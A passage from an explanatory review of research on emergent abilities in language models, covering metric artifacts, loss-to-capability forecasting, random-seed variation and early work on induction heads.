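So a score's rise can look sudden and unpredictable even though the model improved smoothly. The first premise is the weak point, and it needs checking task by task, because dilution means that a smooth average loss doesn't guarantee a smooth loss on the task's own answers.

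The argument shows only that scoring *can* produce a jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious about how often it does. In their preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but in the published version they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and accepted that some other abilities might really appear abruptly.

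### GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then jumped as model size increased. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this score, the models improved steadily with size.

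"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports results with more test problems, which made it possible to detect lower success rates. Every model then scored above chance, even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as expected if per-token errors compound. This is the more useful result for early warning because the original strict score still shows a signal in models that had seemed to have no ability.

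Berti and colleagues dispute that the jumps disappeared. The chart with more test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. They also find the edit-distance curves irregular, and object that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the fit to their mathematical model by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. Four models are also too few to show that a curve is smooth. The largest has 26 times the parameters of the next largest, so a sudden change between them would look the same on the chart as a gradual one.

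### The scores behind the claimed jumps

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked which scoring methods produce the jumps in BIG-Bench. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable score for a task. Using breakthroughness, they found possible jumps under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match.

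The 92% is suggestive, but it needs to be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most of the jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. The count of five metrics depends on a cutoff, which Berti and colleagues report as a breakthroughness of 100 and consider far too strict. The family in the table above that goes from 20% to 90% in one step would fall well below that cutoff.

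A more direct check is to score the same task in two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and re-scored them with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison and say that accuracy on one of them, about Swahili proverbs, had not jumped in the first place.

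Schaeffer and colleagues also point out a multiple-comparisons problem. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations. Someone who searches that many curves will find a few that jump by chance.

Wei and colleagues' breakdown by subject is some evidence against compounding as the main cause of the jumps. Scores jumped on a relatively low percentage of arithmetic and mathematics tasks, though arithmetic should have had an above-average percentage if long answers and many steps caused most of the jumps. The highest percentages were in areas such as analogical reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding. Most subjects had fewer than 20 tasks, and many multi-step tasks were still too hard for any model, so the pattern might change with larger models. But it suggests that the threshold in multiple-choice scoring needs explaining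 at least as much as compounding does.

### Induced jumps in vision models

The third test applied the argument to image-processing networks, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. They then defined a new score, the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score jumped as the networks got larger, much like the published curves for language models.

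"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports similar jumps, produced deliberately, in networks that recognize handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly, but the share of sets in which the network recognized every character rose late and fast. In one version, a network had to get up to ten digits right in a row.

These experiments prove that a choice of score is enough to create a jump, but they don't show that it created the jumps in language models. They do shift some of the burden of proof onto anyone who claims that a network changed suddenly inside. A curve that stays flat and then rises is weak evidence of such a change, because researchers can produce one through their choice of score.

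### Tasks where only a complete answer is useful

Hu and colleagues reject explaining jumps by changing the score. They argue that a smooth alternative metric can't account for the sudden rise in exact match, which is what they care about. Exact correctness also matters for many dangerous tasks. An exploit with one wrong memory address usually does nothing, so someone worried about cyberattacks needs to know when models will write working exploits, even if the number of wrong tokens falls steadily beforehand.

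Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgments of quality have thresholds of their own. Whether they do probably varies by task. A programmer can repair a function that is almost right, so partial success has some value, but a user who can't recognize a mistake gets much less from a nearly correct answer.

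The strict score on a benchmark usually allows one attempt, so it can warn too late about tasks that a model can retry many times. If a computer can easily check each answer, as it often can with code, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. A strict score of 1% would then be almost as worrying as one of 100%. If each failed attempt uses substantial resources or exposes the attacker, only a high success rate is useful, and the strict score can give a warning at about the right time.

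### Success rates too small for ordinary tests

Hu and colleagues keep the strict score but measure it more finely using PassUntil, the repeated sampling method described in the previous section. They usually stop sampling a question after one or two successes.

Stopping at the first success saves compute but inflates estimates of low success rates. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000, because lucky early successes count heavily. The inflation is proportionally greater at lower rates, so growth also looks somewhat less steep than it is. The method is better for showing that an ability exists and is growing than for measuring how strong it is.

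Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on code and other text, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the smaller models to forecast the success rate of the largest, fitting a separate curve to each question and using the loss on the correct answer where a question had too few successes:

| Task | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs), first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
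| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The Emoji Movie result is the most relevant to early warning because the task is a standard example of an emergent ability. A model with a success rate of 0.26% would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test, yet the forecast of that rate was only about a fifth too high. However, none of these success rates is large, and 2.4 billion parameters was small even in 2023. The results support forecasts of the early part of the curve, where gains are hard to detect, but don't show whether forecasts would stay accurate through the steep part.

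The tasks from the previous section that improved faster than the scaling law allows were five of eight puzzles in which the model has to pick up an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. Hu and colleagues could not classify the other three because the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. They ruled out multi-step reasoning as the explanation for the faster improvement. If every step follows the scaling law, the easy steps soon stop mattering and progress depends on the hardest one, so it slows. They also warn that a curve fitted to early progress can fail if a stronger mechanism takes over in larger models. The five tasks improved smoothly, but a forecaster who relied on the standard curve would have expected the ability later than it arrived.

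### Jumps in graded scores

Wei and colleagues had already found three tasks with written answers that jumped under every metric BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. This is some evidence that scoring does not explain every jump, but metrics that give partial credit can still exaggerate small differences. One of them, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. It can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because the answer contains no four-word sequence. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

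Scores based directly on probabilities provide better evidence. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. Accuracy on a Persian question-answering task jumps, but performance on this score improved smoothly. Scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench's arithmetic task still rose sharply.

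Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by difficulty and found two opposite trends within the flat stretch before the jump. On hard questions, models at first got worse with size and later improved. On easy ones, they improved, got worse and improved again. The trends roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began to rise again, at about the model size where the overall score started to climb sharply. One hard question was where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave the correct option an average probability of only 0.18, compared with 0.29 for the option that would be right without the "doesn't". They seem to have learned the topic before they learned to handle the negation. Averaging a graded score over a whole test can therefore hide changes that show up when questions are grouped.

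Du and colleagues, discussed in the next section, also found jumps that remained under two graded scores. In a study summarized by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorized almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, so strict scoring can't have created them.

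Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, add chance to the explanation. They trained about 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that succeeded and one of networks that mostly failed. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size. Someone who trained one network per size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

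The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. They also found clusters in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and continued training each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some copies scored near zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the answers was clustered too, but the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth hump, so a developer watching only training loss could not have told which copies would succeed.

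The low cluster mostly consisted of copies that had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the result partly reflects whether the copies learned the format rather than what they knew. Resetting the last layers of a small model is also a low-compute substitute for training a large one from scratch many times. But a laboratory normally trains only one model at its largest size, so if large models vary in the same way, the timing of some jumps will depend partly on chance.

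By contrast, Sun and Wang, whom Berti and colleagues also summarize, studied far more models and found no sharp jump as a function of size on any of 12 benchmarks. They analysed 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Individual model families could still have jumps. If different families jump at different sizes, pooling them produces a gradual curve, for the same reason that averaging over seeds did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

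*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. The evidence supports this conclusion and Schaeffer and colleagues' published claim that some of the jumps are artifacts, but not the stronger claim in their preprint.

### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests account for many of the reported jumps, and smoother scoring helps less with them than Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA result suggested. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to accuracy on 12 benchmarks, using five families of open models. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write.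 Exponentiating this gives a probability, and dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is larger than any other option's, and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented question with two options:

| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of wrong option | Loss on correct option | Correct option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
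| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.9 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 1 |

The loss falls by more than half from the small model to the medium one because the medium model is more likely to reply with one of the two options, but it is no better at choosing between them. Accuracy improves later, when the probabilities of the two options diverge, as they did on Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks.

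To see where the link with compute weakens, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, for every question, how strongly each quantity correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Exponentiating the log-probability did not change the ranking of the models. When the calculation included the wrong options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. The share was similar for the Brier score and lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

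The wrong options matter because whether a model answers correctly depends on how it divides probability among them, as well as on the probability it gives the right answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is split evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets 0.5, the model answers incorrectly. These shifts don't average out over many questions, because moving probability between two wrong options changes accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

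Low correlations on single questions don't prove that the average score of a whole benchmark is unpredictable. The largest models in the study had only 13 billion parameters and may be close to guessing on hard tests, which leaves little improvement for accuracy to measure. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that a forecaster could recover the regularity of the loss by replacing accuracy with the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of every wrong option, question by question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right one.

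### Sharpness and predictability

Re-scoring is much better evidence about whether a jump is sharp than about whether it could have been predicted, because researchers usually choose the graded score after they have seen the jump. With 39 metrics available, someone who already knows the outcome can often find one that makes the curve smooth, but this does not tell a forecaster which metric to watch for the next ability. Wei and colleagues wrote that their own loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict when a jump would come.

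Those loss curves also covered only tasks on which performance had jumped. BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at chance. If the loss was also falling on those tasks, which could happen if larger models were just getting better at the expected format, it would have warned of dozens of jumps where none had occurred. A useful test would choose the graded score in advance and include the tasks on which performance stayed flat.

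A jump can also be sharp and still predictable. Berti and colleagues quote Ganguli and colleagues' results on three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Under the compounding formula, the negative logarithm of the score falls as a power of model size. Fitting the formula to the first two scores predicts about 72% for the largest model. The forecast uses only strict scores, but those scores must be accurate. If the smallest model had scored 2%, the forecast would have been 56%, and if it had scored zero on a small test, no forecast would have been possible. The forecast also assumes that the task follows the formula, which five of Hu and colleagues' puzzles did not.

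To use a graded score as a warning, a forecaster also has to know which value of it corresponds to success on the strict score. The easiest way to find out is to look at models that already succeed, and Wu and Lo note that most attempts to predict emergent abilities include such models in the fit. A curve fitted this way can describe a jump well, but for a new ability there are no successful models to include until the ability has appeared.

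## Training runs compared at equal loss

A chart of task scores against model size doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of how well a model has learned to predict text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the example of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which used less compute than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but can beat it on MMLU because it was trained on more text with better filtering. If ability depends on loss, the size at which a skill appears might just be the size at which a particular model family's loss gets low enough.

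To test whether loss predicts task scores whatever the model's size, researchers train models of several sizes on the same text and save copies, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. They then plot each checkpoint's task scores against its loss. If the checkpoints of all sizes fall on one curve, loss is enough to predict the score. If each size has its own curve, something besides loss matters. Each training run supplies many points instead of one, which also fills in the gaps between model sizes.

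### OPT models at equal perplexity

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints from Meta's open OPT models in six sizes between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt.

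Models of different sizes mostly had about the same average accuracy when they reached the same perplexity on held-out text. At equal compute, smaller models were more accurate than larger ones, except for the very smallest. After the same number of training tokens, larger models were more accurate. Perplexity was therefore a better guide to accuracy than compute or the number of training tokens.

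Xia and colleagues also looked separately at 12 tasks with steady gains and six with breakthroughs. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.08). In the two largest models, the gap between the perplexities of the right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. But when they followed individual breakthrough tasks through training, they saw noisy, continuous growth and no sudden change.

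Models with equal perplexity still made different predictions on some text. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the 125-million-parameter model gave high probability and the 30-billion-parameter model gave low probability. The text was grammatical but made little sense. One passage, for example, began by calling it fortunate that the day "wasn't all that great". Models of every size at first got better at predicting such text, but the larger ones later got worse while the smallest did not. Overall perplexity was a less reliable guide to a model's predictions on this kind of text.

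### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained their own models on a mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each of these 28 runs completed its own learning-rate schedule, the planned reduction in the size of the training updates, so their results don't depend on checkpoints from unfinished runs.

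They tested the models on six kinds of task in both languages:

| Task | English test | Chinese test | Loss at which scores begin to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rising from the start |
| Choosing a likely continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rising from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Rising from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rising from the start |
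| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | About 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | About 2.2 |

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on the same curve on all 12 tests. When they plotted scores against compute, the points formed separate curves on most tests. Results for LLaMA and Pythia also mostly fell on shared curves when plotted against loss. One exception was LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter model, which scored lower than smaller models at the same loss early in training. Du and colleagues suspect this came from smoothing in the published charts they read the figures from.

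They propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If the threshold is $\eta$ and loss falls with model size as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ for a fixed amount of training text, the ability appears at

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A threshold in loss therefore produces a threshold in model size. Training on more text lowers the loss of every model, so a smaller model can then reach the loss threshold.

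Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation predicts that graded scores improve before strict ones. Du and colleagues tested this on MMLU and C-Eval and found that the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score, which measures squared error, improved earlier, but they argue that this isn't evidence of earlier progress on the task. On a four-option test, a model that always answers "A" with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without using the questions at all. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so they might only have been learning to spread their guesses more evenly.

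Xia and colleagues present evidence that perplexity on the correct options improves smoothly on BIG-Bench. Du and colleagues reject this evidence for similar reasons, since the wrong options also become more likely.

### Is there a tipping point?

Du and colleagues describe the loss of 2.2 as a tipping point. The claim that models of different sizes begin to beat chance at about the same loss has reasonable support, because it held for all three large runs, but no other runs crossed the threshold. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four hard tests, which fits the claim but doesn't test where the threshold is. Pythia and LLaMA can't provide the missing evidence, because even the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the LLaMA results include no training curves for those tests.

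Exam questions and word problems share a threshold, but the four tests provide fewer than four independent cases, because the Chinese word problems are translations of the English ones and C-Eval closely resembles MMLU. Learning to handle multiple-choice questions probably doesn't fully explain the threshold on the exams, since scores on RACE, which has a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the exams and word problems have a threshold because they are harder than the other tests.

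The evidence for suddenness is weaker. Scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend rather than jump, which is compatible with the continuous growth that Xia and colleagues saw. The rise would be even slower if plotted against compute, because lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.09 takes ten times the compute on the illustrative scaling curve from the first section.

The tests differ in how small a gain they could reveal before the curves bend. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the sampling error at chance level is only about 0.4 percentage points, and a substantial gain would have been visible. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a model that solved one in a thousand would get one or two right, which looks like zero on a chart. Du and colleagues did not apply graded scores to the GSM8K word problems, where compounding over several solution steps could explain the late rise. Wu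 and Lo found that even on the exams, an average over the whole test can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions.

If the flat stretch is as uninformative as it looks, the graded scores would have provided no early warning. The loss could still provide one if someone knew the threshold. On the same illustrative curve, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes nearly six times the compute, which is a useful margin. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it, and they warn that larger models need not have further tipping points.

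### The effect of training data

The number 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' tokenizer and mixture of text. It is close to the 2.08 at which OPT's breakthrough tasks began to improve sharply, but the two losses come from different tokenizers and test text, so the similarity means little. Even with a common measure of loss, the relation between loss and ability depends heavily on the models' training text.

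Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to tasks, and found that the two follow a shifted power law:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}},$$

where the $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted numbers. They then changed one thing at a time, such as the training data or the network design, and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

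Model size, the length of text a model can take in and the optimizer settings they compared made almost no difference. The tokenizer made little difference once they measured loss in bits per byte. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, also had only a slight effect. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Here are three of their transformers, each with 417 million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training:

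| Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on five tasks | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models predict general text equally well, averaged over five collections, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on the tasks. MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of that difference. On HellaSwag, the model trained on general web pages is slightly better. So the choice of data affects which abilities a model has at a given loss, as well as how good it is overall. Some of the MMLU gap may reflect familiarity with the format of exam questions, which can't be distinguished from knowledge by measuring loss on correct answers.

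Changing the training data can therefore make task scores diverge from their forecast. A developer who adds more mathematics to the data could see mathematics scores rise above the old loss-to-task curve, although nothing abrupt happened during training. Scores can also fall below the curve if a new mixture lowers the average loss through text that has little to do with the ability being tested.

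Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on answers rather than accuracy, so their smooth curves give only limited evidence about jumps. One Mamba model never scored above chance on the science test ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the power law as closely as on other tests. Anyone who took this steady improvement as a sign that a new skill was coming would have raised a false alarm, at least within the range of training the study covered.

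### Models that adapt differently

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences between models with the same training data and practically the same loss. They used artificial text so they could calculate the true probability of every token and therefore the lowest possible loss. In one dataset of sentences generated by a random grammar, this minimum was 3.196. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one.

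To measure what the models had learned, Liu and colleagues mostly used a *linear probe*. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, for example to identify a hidden part of a sentence's grammatical structure. They compared three models on two such tasks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
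| Training designed to harm later adaptation | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Liu and colleagues simulated the lookup table instead of training it. It has the best possible loss and the worst accuracy: it gives the right probabilities but has no useful internal description of the sentence. They also found that accuracy kept improving when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models were also more accurate, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset, with almost the same loss.

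Liu and colleagues explain this by *flatness*, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings can reach the minimum loss. Random variation between batches of training data keeps changing the parameters even after the network reaches that minimum, and the researchers prove that under certain assumptions this noise pushes the network towards flatter settings. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, which is lower for flatter settings. On a third grammar task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the deliberately harmed one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

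Du and colleagues object that these results concern models close to the minimum possible loss, whereas large language models are far from it. They also note that Liu and colleagues trained the models further for each task, while Du and colleagues only prompted theirs. The second difference is fundamental because two models that assign the same probabilities to every text will give the same answers to every prompt, even if their internal representations differ. Those internal differences affect the answers only after someone adapts the models. Equal loss is therefore weaker evidence about what a model could do after fine-tuning than about what it can do now.

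### Differences between random seeds

Two runs with the same data, design and training method can still turn out differently by chance. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some networks succeeded and others failed, although they differed only in their random seed.

A split like this can make a jump appear or disappear, depending on how researchers summarize the runs. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and that 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 9% to 36%, 54% and 81%, but the most common score is 0% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two. Someone who trains one model per size will probably see something like that jump and conclude that the ability appeared between the second size and the third.

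In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the most common accuracy across seeds jumped at a certain network size, while the average mostly rose gradually. On a counting task, one seed's scores rose almost in a straight line with size, and another's jumped. Average accuracy on that task fell as networks grew over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

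An average score can also hide what individual networks have learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions in artificial English, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% because they had learned neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, and some scored zero. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that each score about 70%, or from a group in which seven out of ten have mastered the correct rule and the rest score zero.

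The split may be useful as a warning. In the addition experiments, the first successes appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer could therefore train many small models with different seeds and look at the best result instead of the average. This is practical only for small models, and the first success might still come at a size too large to train repeatedly.

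Zhao and colleagues reset part of a trained model in their experiment with the language model Qwen. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* adds evidence from complete pretraining runs, using five sizes of Pythia from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. Abilities again appeared abruptly and at random times. These models are small, so it remains unclear how much seeds matter at the scale of current frontier models.

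### Particle physics and chemistry

Two studies from 2026 tested the link between loss and ability on scientific data, with apparently opposite results. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) pretrained transformers to sort simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in an accelerator, into 210 categories. They used small training runs to predict the loss of five larger models to within 1%. The larger models used up to 113 times more compute than any of the small runs.

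They then fine-tuned 141 pretrained models for two tasks, recognizing jets from top quarks and telling quark jets from gluon jets. Models with lower pretraining loss consistently did better, though the best models did not follow this pattern perfectly. The main score was background rejection, which is the total number of unwanted jets divided by the number the classifier wrongly accepts when it keeps half of the wanted ones. Among the five large models, the second smallest had a lower loss than the smallest (0.771 versus 0.786) but also a lower background rejection in the top-quark task (606 versus 616). The largest model scored 651.

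Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, pretrained models to fill in hidden symbols in strings that represent molecules. They then tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's biological activity or quantum properties. Pretraining loss fell with more parameters, more data and longer training. Task results usually improved with model size, but stopped improving or got worse beyond a few billion tokens of data.

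Loss failed most clearly as a guide to task results during longer training. Sagawa and Kojima followed one model through four passes over the data, and its task results peaked before the end of the first pass. With linear probes, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. Flatness also kept improving while task results stagnated, so Liu and colleagues' explanation doesn't work as a practical guide for these models.

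The results most likely differ because pretraining resembled the tasks more closely in the jet study than in the chemical one. Uslu and colleagues acknowledge that their 210 categories overlap with the distinctions in their two tests, whereas a model can get better at the notation of molecules without learning much about how they behave in the body. The studies also varied different things. Uslu and colleagues compared separate models of different sizes and training lengths, and their smaller runs never repeated a jet. The chemical models did fairly well when only size varied and failed most clearly when one small model kept training on the same data. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, but the chemical case shows that loss can keep falling long after a model has stopped learning anything useful for the task.

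### Coverage

Text prediction is closer to most language tasks than chemical notation is to toxicity, but post-training introduces another gap. In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that what matters for post-training is whether the pretrained model gives good answers enough probability to produce them occasionally. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a model has sampled, so it has nothing to reinforce if a good answer never comes up. They measure this with the *coverage profile*,

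$$\mathrm{Cov}_M = \Pr\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} \ge M\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer drawn from good data. It is the share of good answers that the model makes at least $M$ times too unlikely, so a lower value is better.

Average loss can't tell where the missing probability is. Here are two invented models on prompts with one right answer each:

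| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.1 on every prompt | Almost 1 on 90% of prompts, one in ten billion on the rest |
| Average loss per answer | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Success with one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Success within 50 attempts | 99.5% | 90% |

Model B scores far higher on an ordinary test. But Model A can find a right answer to almost every prompt within 50 attempts, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward on almost every prompt. On a tenth of the prompts, Model B could improve only if what it learned from other prompts carried over.

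Pretraining can still be good preparation under this argument. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than loss as training data grows. The loss on a whole answer adds up over its tokens, so it can remain high for long answers even when the model gives only a few good answers far too low a probability. Loss may therefore understate how ready a model is for post-training. However, measuring coverage requires good answers, which may not exist for an ability that no model has yet.

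### When loss is a usable index

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and state its main condition, that the pretraining data stay fixed. They rely on it to study network designs with small models. Their claim that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities goes further than the evidence they cite from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured losses on answers. The direct evidence on accuracy comes mainly from Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues, who each found the correspondence within model families that shared data and a tokenizer.

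Even when models are trained on the same data, equal loss does not always mean equal task performance. The correspondence is most reliable for models that are prompted without further training, on tasks that resemble the pretraining text, and while the loss is still well above its minimum. It is also more reliable for averages over many tasks than for a single ability close to its threshold, where two runs that differ only in their random seed can give opposite results.

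These conditions can hold when a laboratory trains a series of small models on the exact data mixture planned for its next large one. Two-step forecasts, which predict loss from compute and then scores from loss, usually start this way. The conditions rarely hold between one generation of products and the next, because data and post-training both change. An outsider comparing models from two companies usually can't check whether their training data were similar.

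## Sudden changes inside networks during training

Most of the jumps described so far are in test scores, and the scoring method may account for part of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining what a network computes at successive checkpoints. If the internal workings also change abruptly, some jumps are real, and an internal change that comes before the change in behaviour might serve as a warning. Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, but the studies in this section follow individual networks through training, so here a change is "sudden" if it takes up a small part of the run.

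### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a pair of heads in different layers that together continue repeated patterns. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token's internal representation. The second, the *induction head*, uses this information to find what followed the current token last time, and makes the same continuation more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair raises the probability of "sat". It does the same when a random string of tokens repeats, so the network isn't just reproducing phrases from its training text.

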